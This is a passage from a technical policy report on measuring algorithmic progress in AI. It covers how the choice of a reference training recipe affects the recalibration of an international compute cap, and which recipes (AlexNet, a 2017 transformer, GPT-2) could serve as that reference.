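| Change to the recipe | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention (each token looks at only some earlier tokens) | 0.52 | 0.96 |
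| Multi-query attention (parts of the attention calculation share parameters) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalization (keeps values inside the network in a stable range) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding (a way of representing word order) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention (a faster way to run attention on the chip) | 3.48 | 1.80 |

A value below 1 means that the change wastes compute. Sanderson and colleagues had expected the first two changes to help only at larger scale, and both did become less harmful in the larger model. They had expected the others to help equally at every scale, but the combined gain fell from 3.5 to 1.8 when the model roughly doubled in size. Every value in the table moves towards 1 as the model grows. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The pattern may also partly reflect where training stopped, because all runs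 ended after 50,000 steps, while a full-size model of this type takes about 600,000 to converge. Even so, these results don't support treating the gains as constants.

### Progress at a fixed amount of compute

If much of the measured gain comes from using more compute, progress should look slower when compute stays the same. Forethought makes this comparison with numbers from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency relative to an LSTM rose 21,400-fold for a developer who kept up with the largest training runs, doubling about every 7 months. For a developer who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it rose 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months.

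Even the slower rate depends heavily on the switch to the transformer, which accounts for most of the 155-fold gain. Without that switch, the doubling time would be far longer. An analyst who started the series in 2018, with the transformer already in use, would find much slower progress at this scale. The fixed-compute figure is also uncertain. In the first version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues put algorithmic progress at 10¹⁸ FLOP at only 20× over about ten years, which is hard to reconcile with 155× over eight. Both totals in the comparison predate the revision that halved the estimate for 2012 to 2023.

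The proposed agreement to cap training runs at 10²⁴ operations assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Forethought concludes that if most past gains depended on growing training runs, that rate would be too high once runs stopped growing, and a fixed cap would slow progress more than its designers expected.

The argument is strongest for pre-training. Developers now also train models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Forethought suspects that this method works better at larger scale, because a very weak model rarely succeeds and so has little to learn from. But nobody has measured how the method's compute multiplier changes with scale.

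### Estimates drawn from published models

Experiments with old recipes are rare, and most estimates of progress, like Ho and colleagues', come from models that developers have already released. Ho and colleagues assign the same efficiency to every developer in a given year. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) argues that this assumption can badly distort the estimate.

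Developers differ in skill, and they decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. If the most skilled developers also use the largest datasets, the equation attributes some of the effect of their skill to data, and the estimated rate of progress is too low. Skilled developers may instead use less data because they can release a leading model without more, in which case the estimated rate is too high.

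Whitfill simulated both cases using the real dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' study and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The method estimated 16.5% a year when the correlation between skill and dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact sizes of these errors depend on how much skill varies between developers, which Whitfill had to assume.

Some evidence suggests that the estimated rate of progress is too high. The constant β in the scaling law describes how quickly loss falls as the dataset grows. Experiments that hold the recipe fixed put it at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to β, so a value nine times too small makes the rate nine times too high. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their data, and Whitfill offers the factor of nine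 only as a rough first pass. Applied to the whole rate, this correction would reduce estimated progress from 2.8-fold a year to about 12% a year.

Epoch AI's newsletter author, who worked on the historical estimate, concedes that the criticism is potentially devastating, but his best guess is still that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. This is one person's view, and it covers later stages of training as well as pre-training. He bases it on several different methods that all give gains of several-fold a year, although the error bars of the individual estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold.

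He also finds his guess of 10-fold a year hard to explain. DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2, so at that rate its recipe would be about a million times as efficient. Their architectures don't look different enough to explain that. He thinks better data and scale-dependent gains both contribute, but isn't sure they add up to the full amount. In his view, scale alone can't explain the past year's progress, because models improved without much growth in training compute.

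Epoch AI's 10-fold guess isn't directly comparable with the 2.1-fold rate from Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. The 2.1-fold rate leaves out post-training, is measured against a named reference recipe, and applies at the scale of the largest runs. Epoch AI's figure describes how much less compute a typical later model needs to match an earlier one, whatever recipe the earlier one used.

Observational data also can't easily show whether gains depend on scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many models' test results on a single measure of capability, looks for later models that match an earlier model's capability with less compute. Measuring how the gain varies with scale would require earlier models that span several orders of magnitude in compute, and there were too few. The direct estimates of the gain range from 2-fold to 400-fold a year.

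### The performance level matters too

Even after choosing a reference recipe, an analyst has to decide how good a model must be before the comparison counts. In image recognition, OpenAI chose AlexNet's accuracy as the standard. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) tests how much that choice matters by estimating how quickly the compute needed to reach different levels of accuracy falls. The last column converts each halving time into an annual gain:

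| Share of images the model must classify correctly | Time for required compute to halve | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months | 2.9× |
| 70% | 7.5 months | 3.0× |
| 80% | 6.7 months | 3.5× |
| 84% | 5.4 months | 4.7× |
| 88% | 0.67 months | about 250,000× |

AlexNet reached about 63%. The best models at the time of the study reached about 87% without extra training data, so the last row is at the limit of what was then possible. When models have only just reached an accuracy level, the compute it requires can fall extremely fast for a short time. No one should expect a 250,000-fold gain to last a year, but an index tied to the newest achievements would keep including these short periods of rapid gains.

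Language models show the same problem. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines models released between 2023 and 2025. It uses several performance levels on an index that averages ten common tests. For each level, it fits a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, to estimate how fast the compute requirement fell. The median across levels is a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average is about 60-fold. The author expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

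The estimated gain varies widely between score levels. The line implies a gain of about 30,000-fold a year at a score of 45, which Epoch AI dismisses as an outlier, but only about 2-fold at 50, the next level up. The 2-fold figure is based on only two models, released five weeks apart.

One critic objected that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were the main cause of the high estimate. AI researchers widely regard both as inefficient, using large amounts of compute to make up for weaker methods. If the first model to reach a level was wasteful, later models can easily reach it with less compute, so the measured compute requirement falls steeply even if the best developers have made little progress. The author repeated the analysis without those two models. The weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold a year and the median stayed at 16-fold, so the critic withdrew the claim that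 they were the main cause. He still considered the method unreliable because its results varied so much with choices that shouldn't matter.

MIRI's estimate is also narrower in scope than its size suggests, because it measures catch-up, meaning how little compute later developers need to reproduce a capability that already exists. They can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the usual compute count for the small model leaves out the compute used to train the large one. In one early case that Epoch AI describes, DistilBERT kept 97% of its larger teacher's capability with 3% of the training compute. This method saves compute for developers with access to the teacher, but it wouldn't have produced the teacher itself.

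## When does the choice of base change a training cap?

Regulators can use an effective-compute index to adjust a legal limit even if the index grows by 63% a year against one reference recipe and by 0% against another, because the recalibration rule uses only the ratio of the index values for the old and new recipes. If regulators measure both recipes at the same level of performance, the reference recipe cancels out of the ratio and doesn't affect the cap. The choice of reference matters when the two values come from different points on the scaling curves, and it can then move the cap by a factor of ten or more.

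### The base cancels at a fixed level of performance

Pick a loss, and let B, O and N be the compute that the base recipe, the old recipe and the new recipe need to reach it. The old recipe's index value is its compute multiplier over the base, B/O, and the new recipe's value is B/N. The recalibration rule then gives

new cap = old cap × (B/O) / (B/N) = old cap × N/O

B cancels out, so for the invented recipes introduced at the start, switching from the middle recipe to the new one lowers the cap to 40% of its old value, whether the index goes from 2 to 5 or from 0.4 to 1.

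The proof requires only that B, O and N all refer to the same loss, so the curves need not be parallel. The obvious choice is the loss that the old recipe reaches at the old cap. O then equals the old cap, and the new cap is N, the compute the new recipe needs to produce an equally good model.

The scaling curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted allow a worked example with real recipes. Solving their equation, L − 1.9 = k × C^(−s), for the compute gives

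C = (k / (L − 1.9))^(1/s)

Suppose the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP and developers use the "retro" transformer, the design close to that of 2017. On its fitted curve, the best legal model has a loss of about 2.45. The last column gives the compute that each recipe needs to match it:

| Recipe | k | s | Compute for a loss of about 2.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 | 5.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Retro transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 | 10²⁴ FLOP |
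| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 | 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP |

When developers switch to the modern transformer, the cap should therefore fall to 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Regulators who use the LSTM as their base get the same answer. At this loss, the retro transformer's multiplier over the LSTM is about 5,800 and the modern transformer's is about 13,900, and 10²⁴ × 5,800 / 13,900 is again 4.2 × 10²³.

These figures illustrate the algebra but are a poor guide to setting a real cap, because they rely on about one order of magnitude of data to project over seven more. Even rounding in the published exponents matters. The retro transformer's exponent could be anywhere between 0.0885 and 0.0895, which puts the new cap between 3.1 × 10²³ and 5.7 × 10²³. If the two transformers' curves are instead parallel, as Gundlach and colleagues believe, their two estimates of the constant gain, 1.33 and 2.7, put the cap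 at 7.5 × 10²³ and 3.7 × 10²³ respectively. All of this uncertainty is in N/O, the comparison between the old and new recipes, so no choice of base can remove it.

The proof uses a property that price statisticians call circularity. An index passes the circularity test if its change from the first period to the third equals its change from the first to the second times its change from the second to the third. *The tests*, an online guide to price-index theory, explains that this property justifies chaining an index and moving its base. Compute multipliers at a fixed loss always pass, because each is a ratio of two numbers. A Laspeyres index, which takes its basket from the earlier of the two periods, fails. In the example of the bread-and-computing household, prices fall 10% between 2020 and 2024 when measured with the 2020 basket. They fall 31% when the index is chained through 2022, with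 the 2020 basket for the first step and the 2022 basket for the second.

The choice of base can also change the cap when regulators average multipliers from several tests. The new recipe in an earlier example needed a tenth of the old recipe's compute in programming and half of it in translation. If the base recipe needs ten times as much compute as the old one in programming and the same amount in translation, the arithmetic mean of the two multipliers is 5.5 for the old recipe and 51 for the new one, so the cap falls 9.3-fold. If the base instead needs ten times as much in translation and the same amount in programming, the means are 5.5 and 15, and the cap falls only 2.7-fold. A geometric mean with equal weights gives a 4.5-fold cut with either base, because the base's compute cancels within each test before the averaging. Other weights can change the size of the cut, but it still doesn't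 depend on the base, provided that regulators keep the weights and the performance level in each test fixed.

### An index that rises because training runs grow

Regulators could estimate how much compute the reference recipe would have needed to match each year's largest models, instead of comparing recipes at a fixed loss. The performance level then rises over time as developers spend more, and the base no longer cancels out.

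Suppose a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP takes effect when the largest runs use about 8.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Developers keep the same mixture-of-experts recipe and multiply their compute by 4.1 each year, the historical rate that Gundlach and colleagues adopt, so they reach the cap after five years. An index based on the LSTM and growing at 63% a year rises 11.5-fold in that time, and a regulator who then recalibrates lowers the cap to about 8.7 × 10²² FLOP. An index based on a dense transformer does not change, so the cap stays at 10²⁴ FLOP.

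Nobody has invented a new algorithm in either case, so 10²⁴ is the right answer and the cap based on the LSTM is more than eleven times too strict. If the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grows with scale, as Forethought argues, the second index would also rise without any new algorithm, though more slowly than the first.

The fitted equation shows where the growth comes from. Setting the losses of two recipes equal and solving for the base's compute gives

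compute multiplier ∝ C^(s_new/s_base − 1)

where C is the compute of the new recipe's run. With the LSTM as the base, the exponent is 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39. Multiplying C by 4.1 then raises the index by about 73%, somewhat more than the published 63%. With the retro transformer as the base, the exponent is only 0.045. The index grows by 6.5% a year, and five years of growth lower the cap to 7.3 × 10²³. If the two exponents are equal, the index doesn't grow at all.

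### A laboratory multiplier applied at the cap

A regulator who compares recipes side by side avoids counting the growth of training runs as progress. But nobody will want to spend 10²⁴ FLOP on an obsolete recipe for each comparison, let alone the 10²⁷ or more that an LSTM would need, so the tests will be small. The next table gives the modern transformer's multiplier at different scales, calculated from the fitted curves:

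| Compute of the modern transformer's run | Multiplier over the LSTM | Multiplier over the retro transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ FLOP | 37 | 1.2 |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 91 | 1.3 |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 540 | 1.6 |
| 10²² FLOP | 3,200 | 2.0 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 19,000 | 2.5 |

Only the top row is close to the range tested in the experiments. The 19,000 figure is especially uncertain, because rounding in the LSTM's exponent alone could put it anywhere from 12,000 to 32,000.

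The scale also has to refer to the compute of a particular recipe. The table fixes the compute of the modern transformer, as the definition of effective compute requires. Gundlach and colleagues' formal definition fixes the compute of the older recipe instead. Under that definition, the multiplier over the LSTM is about 14 at 10¹⁷ FLOP and about 1,200 at 10²⁴. A legal text that cited "the multiplier over an LSTM at 10²⁴ FLOP" would be ambiguous, because the two definitions give multipliers that differ by a factor of 16. With the retro transformer as the base, the two multipliers are 2.5 and 2.4.

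How much damage a laboratory multiplier does depends on what regulators combine it with. Take again the switch from the retro to the modern transformer under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP:

| Where regulators measure the two recipes | New cap with the retro transformer as base | New cap with the LSTM as base |
|---|---|---|
| Both at a loss of 2.45, which the old cap allows | 4.2 × 10²³ | 4.2 × 10²³ |
| Both at a loss of 4.2, in small tests | 8.4 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ |
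| Both with 10²⁴ FLOP | 4.0 × 10²³ | 3.0 × 10²³ |
| Retro with 10²⁴ FLOP, modern with 10¹⁷ FLOP | 8.3 × 10²³ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |

The second row is wrong by a factor of two because the modern recipe's advantage is smaller in small tests, but the base still cancels out. The third row compares the recipes at the same compute rather than the same loss. With 10²⁴ FLOP, the modern transformer reaches a lower loss, and the LSTM does even worse at that loss. Using the LSTM as the base therefore overstates the gain and lowers the cap too far.

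The last row could arise if an agreement stated its limit in LSTM-FLOP. Its drafters would use the retro transformer to convert 10²⁴ FLOP into 5.8 × 10²⁷ LSTM-FLOP, an estimate for the scale of the cap. If a laboratory later reported that the modern transformer was 37 times as efficient as an LSTM, regulators would divide by 37. The discovery should have lowered the cap, but this calculation would raise it 160-fold, to about 370 times the correct value. A regulator would probably notice an error that large. If the exponents differed less, the same mistake might make the cap three times too high, and nobody would notice.

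If the curves are parallel, a multiplier measured at small scale also holds at the cap. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) compares an architecture called NESTOR with a mixture-of-experts model and finds scaling exponents that agree to three digits. NESTOR's measured multiplier is between 1.13 and 1.29 at four scales, with no trend. But the multiplier grows with the length of text the model processes at once, because NESTOR spends less compute on attention. A regulator would therefore have to fix that length even if the curves are parallel.

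In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), by contrast, the curves diverge. A recipe that enlarges the model during training has a multiplier over the ordinary recipe of 1.6 at 10²⁰ FLOP, the end of the measured range, and a projected 2.7 at 10²⁵. The projection passed one check, in which a 7.4-billion-parameter model trained with eight times the compute of the largest run in the fit did slightly better than the curve predicted. A regulator who applied the measured 1.6 to a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, where the projected multiplier is about 2.4, would set the cap about 1.5 times too high.

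Analysts sometimes assume that no such difference exists. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* models capability as a linear function of the logarithm of compute, and assumes that better algorithms shift the line without changing its slope. This assumption guarantees the same multiplier at every scale, whatever the shape of the real curves. The paper acknowledges in its appendix that algorithms might change the slope instead, in which case the gain would depend on the amount of compute.

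### What a recent base and a binding cap can correct

The size of the scale error follows from the same formula as the growth of the index. If regulators measure a multiplier d orders of magnitude below the cap, they misjudge it by a factor of

10^(d × (s_new/s_base − 1))

For seven orders of magnitude, this is about 520 with the LSTM as the base and 2.1 with the retro transformer. A base close to current practice keeps the error small if its curve is nearly as steep as the new recipe's. Recipes that share most of their parts often have similar slopes, as the two transformers do.

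But similar designs can still diverge if developers divide compute differently between a larger model and more data. Kaplan and colleagues published an influential rule for this split in 2020, and Hoffmann and colleagues replaced it in 2022 with one that uses much more data. Gundlach and colleagues use Hoffmann's scaling law to derive the compute multiplier for switching to the newer rule. For runs under the older rule, the multiplier is only 1.01 to 1.07 at 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, but it rises to 3.4 at 10²² and about 18 at 10²⁴.

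The gap arises because the older rule uses compute inefficiently at large scale. With 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer following it would train a model of about 1.2 trillion parameters on only 140 billion tokens. According to Hoffmann and colleagues' law, a model of 11 billion parameters trained on 840 billion tokens does equally well with about 5.7 × 10²² FLOP. A regulator who tested the new rule at 10¹⁹ FLOP would leave the cap unchanged, eighteen times too high, even though the base was the most recent recipe available and had the same architecture. This calculation assumes that the newer law is true and that developers followed the older rule exactly. Gundlach and colleagues caution that for many models nobody knows which rule the developers used.

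Small tests can also overstate the benefit of a new method. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which reports that filtering the training data helps at small amounts of compute but hurts at large ones. A multiplier measured in small tests would then lead regulators to lower the cap to offset a gain that developers at the cap don't get.

A binding cap stops the other error, in which the index rises because runs get bigger. Once every leading developer trains at the cap, compute stops growing, and the index stops rising until somebody finds a better recipe. But the cap doesn't undo earlier errors. In the example that starts at 8.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, if the regulator recalibrates every year with the LSTM-based index, the growing runs and the falling cap meet in the fourth year, at roughly 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. The cap then stays there, at a sixth of what it should be, because the regulator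 took the first index value from much smaller runs.

If the cap binds from the beginning, later recalibrations can correct the first one's error. Suppose developers at the cap switch from the retro to the modern transformer, and regulators measure the LSTM-based index on runs at the cap each time. The first recalibration lowers the cap to 3.0 × 10²³ FLOP, which is too low. The next models are smaller, so their measured advantage over an LSTM is smaller too, and the second recalibration raises the cap to 4.8 × 10²³. The third lowers it to 4.0 × 10²³, and the cap then settles at the correct 4.2 × 10²³. With the retro transformer as the base, the first recalibration gives 4.0 × 10²³ and the second gives 4.2 × 10²³.

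The series converges only if the new recipe's exponent is less than twice the base's. If the base is flatter than that, each correction would be larger than the last. The corrections also require an accurate estimate of how an LSTM would perform at that scale, which nobody has. A law that changes direction every year would also be hard to defend.

A lasting cap could also change which recipes researchers look for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that past algorithms may have favoured large runs because developers expected more compute each year and had no reason to look for anything else. Under a long-term limit, researchers might develop recipes that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. The index would then rise because of real gains at the cap, and regulators would be right to respond. They therefore have reason to keep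 measuring even after a cap stops training runs from growing.

### Old bases in price statistics

Old bases also exaggerate growth in economic statistics, but there the cause is outdated prices, which give computers too much weight in Whelan's calculation. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data* explains that such errors increase with distance from the base year.

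This error can occur only when a price index covers at least two products. If the household in the earlier example bought only computing, its price index would fall by 60% between 2022 and 2024 with any basket, because no weights could go out of date. An effective-compute index can be wrong even with a single test. The multipliers of 37 and 19,000 both come from predicting the next token in the same collection of web text. They differ because the LSTM's and transformer's curves diverge as compute increases, so the error depends on the gap in compute between the test and the cap, and the age of the base has no effect of its own.

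Fenoaltea (2019), in *Of economics and statistics*, rejects the usual account of the price-index problem, and his objection fits the compute index rather well. He imagines hunters who learn to catch beavers in half the time, so they catch twice as many and the price halves, while deer hunting stays the same. Combined output rises by a half at the old prices and by a third at the new ones. In Fenoaltea's view both figures are wrong, because the total value of the beavers hasn't risen. He argues that statisticians make the mistake before any weighting, by counting physical beavers when each beaver has lost half its value.

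Most index-number theorists don't accept that conclusion for output, but LSTM-FLOP do lose value in this way as runs get larger. Ten times as much compute lowers the reducible part of an LSTM's loss by 14% and that of a modern transformer by 19%. An LSTM therefore needs a larger proportional increase in compute to match each further improvement in the transformer, and a modern run of 10²⁴ FLOP counts as 1.9 × 10²⁸ LSTM-FLOP.

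The direction of the error in a compute index also depends on how steep the base's curve is relative to that of the recipe in use, not on which is older. BEA, the bureau behind the American figures, warned that fixed weights overstate growth after the base year and understate it before. A compute index overstates progress if the base has the flatter curve and understates it if the base has the steeper one. If developers kept training LSTMs on 4.1 times as much compute each year and regulators measured them against the modern transformer, the index would fall by about 33% a year. The recalibration rule would then raise the cap by about half each year, although the recipe had not changed.

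## Which training recipe could serve as the reference?

The reference recipe should have a scaling curve about as steep as those of current recipes, so that errors from small tests stay small. An agreement also needs a recipe that inspectors can train themselves, and two inspectors working from the same legal text should get the same curve. Few recipes meet all these conditions, because the best-documented ones are old and small, and the leading laboratories keep their recent ones secret.

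### Six tests for a reference

A good reference recipe would pass six tests:

- Its developers have published all of it, including the training data and the rule for choosing the size of the model.
- An inspector who follows the publication gets the published result.
- The recipe works at or near the scale of the cap.
- It is close to current practice, because a distant base magnifies any error from measuring at the wrong scale.
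- Somebody has tuned it well. If the reference has poor settings, every later recipe looks better than it is.
- It is typical of its time, much as Eurostat wants a base year to be "normal".

Some recipes fail the scale test completely because they stop improving beyond some amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues note that the compute multiplier is then undefined, since the old recipe would need infinite compute to match the new one.

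### AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured the 44-fold gain in training efficiency that made AlexNet the best-known base in image recognition. They retrained AlexNet and most of its successors from public code, and counted the FLOP each network needed to reach AlexNet's "top-5" accuracy of 79.1%, the share of images for which the right label was among the network's five best guesses. The compute needed halved every 16 months from 2012 to 2019. Moore's law would have made hardware 11 times as efficient over the same period.

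AlexNet easily meets the criteria of publication and reproduction. Training it took about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which is little by today's standards. EfficientNet, the newest network in the comparison and the end point of the 44-fold gain, was harder to check. Hernandez and Brown got information about its training compute by writing to its developers.

Even with such a well-documented base, small training decisions change the result. AlexNet trained for 90 epochs (passes through the training images) but had already reached 78.8% accuracy after 62. If training had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold.

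The training schedule mattered even more. The learning rate controls how much the optimizer changes the network at each step, and standard schedules cut it tenfold after 30 epochs, so many of the newer networks reached AlexNet's accuracy at exactly epoch 31. When Hernandez and Brown lowered the rate smoothly instead, the measured efficiency of the newer networks often rose two- to fourfold, although their final accuracy hardly changed. AlexNet kept its original schedule, which is faithful to 2012 but means that only the newer networks had a schedule suited to the test.

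AlexNet can't serve as the base for a cap on language models because it classifies images, and no amount of compute would turn it into a model that predicts text. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is also almost four million times AlexNet's training compute. AlexNet wasn't typical of 2012 either. OpenAI points out that a series starting from it leaves out the progress it represented.

It is still worth copying the method of fixing a level of performance, retraining the old and new recipes from public code, and publishing the raw measurements. Readers can use the raw measurements to catch mistakes in summaries. For example, in OpenAI's public table of efficiency records, the compute needed to match a 2015 network falls from 17 to 0.75 units, a factor of 23, but the table gives the reduction as a factor of 10.

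### "A 2017 transformer" is not one recipe

The transformer is the obvious base for language models, but a law that specified only "a 2017 transformer" would leave most of the training recipe undefined. The original transformer was a translation system. The "retro" transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained predicts web text instead, using the tokenizer from GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model. Another team could choose a different tokenizer and different data and still call the result a 2017 transformer.

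The phrase also says nothing about how to divide compute between a larger model and more data. Neither the 2020 rule nor the 2022 rule that replaced it existed in 2017. Under the older one, known as the Kaplan rule, ten times as much compute means 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as many tokens. Under the newer one, known as the Chinchilla rule after a model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, it means 2.8 times as many parameters and 3.5 times as many tokens. The formulas in Gundlach and colleagues' appendix give these training runs:

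| Training compute | Kaplan rule | Chinchilla rule | Multiplier of Chinchilla over Kaplan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.4 billion parameters, 12 billion tokens | 0.6 billion parameters, 26 billion tokens | 1.2 |
| 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 50 billion parameters, 43 billion tokens | 5.8 billion parameters, 370 billion tokens | 3.7 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.2 trillion parameters, 140 billion tokens | 41 billion parameters, 4 trillion tokens | 18 |

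Suppose an agreement defined its limit as the performance of a 2017 transformer trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. The limit would allow about 18 times as much compute if the drafters assumed the Chinchilla rule rather than the Kaplan rule, even though the architecture is the same.

The multipliers in the table come from the appendix's full formula. The appendix also has a shorter approximation for very large runs, but it gives multipliers of only 9.5 at 10²⁴ FLOP and 1.05 at 1.3 × 10²², so regulators should use the full formula. According to later studies that Gundlach and colleagues cite, the Kaplan rule was wrong partly because it was based on work with small models.

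The phrase is also ambiguous about tuning, because an LSTM trained with settings recommended in 2017 and an LSTM trained as well as possible are quite different references. Dropout settings recommended by a 2017 study raised the loss of Gundlach and colleagues' small LSTM from 5.9 to 6.5. If the slope of their fitted LSTM curve also holds for such a small model, making up that difference would take about eight times as much compute. Dropout helps when a model has so little training text that it starts to memorize it, which rarely happens with large collections of web text.

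An agreement should use a well-tuned version of the reference recipe, because otherwise the index would count fixing bad settings as progress. It could specify a tuning procedure in advance instead of a list of settings. For example, Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each of 11 model sizes, in short runs with 5% of the usual training data, and then fitted a formula that gives the learning rate for any model size.

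The reference also has to be a complete recipe, because the gains from separate parts overlap. Multiplying those gains gives the modern transformer a 21.7-fold advantage over the LSTM, but the measured advantage of the whole recipe was 7.9-fold on the fitted curves, or 5.9-fold in individual training runs.

A team could settle all these questions by writing down one exact version of the 2017 transformer. Gundlach and colleagues have in effect done this by publishing their code and settings, and their final experiments took only three days. But their largest retro transformer had only 29 million parameters, and nobody knows whether the recipe would work at 10²⁴ FLOP. The recipe normalizes the values inside the network after each block of calculations instead of before, which researchers generally consider less stable.

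### GPT-2 and the contribution of data

GPT-2 is a more definite recipe, and it was the starting point for an experiment that separated the gains due to better models from those due to better data. In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) picked one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The model recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, which was developed by the non-profit laboratory Ai2. The text collections run from OpenWebText, a set of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which is far larger and much more elaborately filtered.

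Patel and Han trained each of the 49 combinations of recipe and data once, with about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP each. For their scaling curves, they used five amounts of compute between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP and trained each model at least three times from different random starting points. Every run used the same tokenizer and context length. For each combination and amount of compute, they searched for the best balance between model size and amount of data.

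The study compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice. It couldn't compare their losses on their own training collections, because the collections differ in difficulty. To find a multiplier, it took the score that the 2019 baseline reached with a given amount of compute and looked for the smallest amount with which the newer combination reached the same score.

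The next table shows their results for 2019 to 2025. The last column applies each gain to a cap that started at 10²⁴ FLOP:

| What regulators update | Gain per year | Gain over six years | New cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model recipe only | 1.24× | 3.7× | 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Data only | 1.51× | 12.0× | 8.3 × 10²² FLOP |
| Both | 1.57× | about 15× | 6.7 × 10²² FLOP |

The six-year figure for models and data together comes from compounding the annual rate. The separate gains from models and data multiply to 44, so a regulator who used that product would set the cap about three times too low.

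That gap is surprising, because Patel and Han also conclude that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent. Adding a fixed bonus for each model recipe and each text collection explains 88% of the variation in test scores. But even if the effects on scores add, the compute multipliers may not multiply, because scores may not rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. Patel and Han mention that 1.57 isn't the product of the two separate rates, but they don't explain the difference.

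The results support including data in the index, but the exact numbers shouldn't go into a law. All the runs were at least 100,000 times smaller than a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. Patel and Han think careful filtering may help small models most, because small models have little capacity to spare for useless text, while large models can absorb almost anything. Improvements to models may matter more at large scale, because many of them are meant to keep very large runs stable. The experiment also left out better tokenizers, synthetic text and text from new sources.

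Gundlach and colleagues cite some evidence at larger scales, from a comparison of text collections at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. In that comparison, the developers of one new collection claimed a tenfold gain in efficiency, and most of the older web collections were within a factor of three of one another.

Patel and Han's data also contain examples of unusual years. The Pile, a text collection, scored much worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because it includes patents, computer code, legal opinions and parliamentary debates, which are little help with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. Patel and Han expect the Pile to overtake OpenWebText in larger runs because it contains more text. The NeoX model recipe beat GPT-2 in the smaller runs but lost to it at 10¹⁹ FLOP, which may be noise in the tests. An index that used the Pile as its reference data would show rapid progress afterwards,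 partly because the Pile did so badly on these particular tests.

### What a reference must specify about data

An agreement that names a reference model must also specify the training data, as GPT-2 illustrates. OpenWebText contains only about 9 billion tokens, which under the Chinchilla rule is enough for a single-pass run of up to about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 4 trillion tokens, so it would have to go through the dataset about 450 times. Patel and Han say that even dozens of repetitions give worse results than a larger dataset of lower average quality. An inspector could run GPT-2's architecture at that scale by replacing OpenWebText with a larger dataset, but this would be a new recipe.

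The agreement therefore has to name a specific version of a text collection large enough for a run at the cap, and specify how many times developers may repeat it. It must also state whether better data count as an efficiency gain. They should if the cap is meant to limit what the best legal model can do, because a developer with better data can train a better model with the same number of FLOP. In the table above, leaving data out would put the cap about four times too high.

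Counting data makes the choice of test more important. The AI researcher and blogger Beren, who had proposed much the same experiment and expected data to explain most of the gains, warns that developers increasingly choose data to suit the tests. He compares a recent model to a child drilled for one exam. A model trained this way would look more efficient than an older one even if the older model performed better on everything the test leaves out.

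Measuring loss on a fixed body of ordinary text would reduce this problem, and a reader of Patel and Han's essay thought they should have done this. But a lower loss on ordinary text may not correspond to the abilities that regulators worry about. One of the Gundlach paper's co-authors, replying under Beren's post, says that nobody understands well how loss relates to test performance. A regulator could record both loss and test performance, and treat a large difference between them as a reason to investigate.

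The index needs a rule for whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic training text. Epoch AI, in a joint post with writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, estimates that generating this text took about 25% of the pre-training compute of Microsoft's phi-4 model. The EU's AI Act counts this compute, but President Biden's executive order on AI, which is no longer in force, did not. If the index counts it for only one of the two recipes, reference or new, the multiplier compares two different quantities. The same applies to the compute for training a larger "teacher" model.

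### The frontier of 2023

A 2023 base would be closer to current practice than GPT-2, but that year's leading model, GPT-4, can't serve as the reference. OpenAI released it in March 2023 without publishing its size, architecture, training data or training compute, so an inspector couldn't reproduce its training recipe. Access to the finished model wouldn't help, because a scaling curve requires training the same recipe at several sizes.

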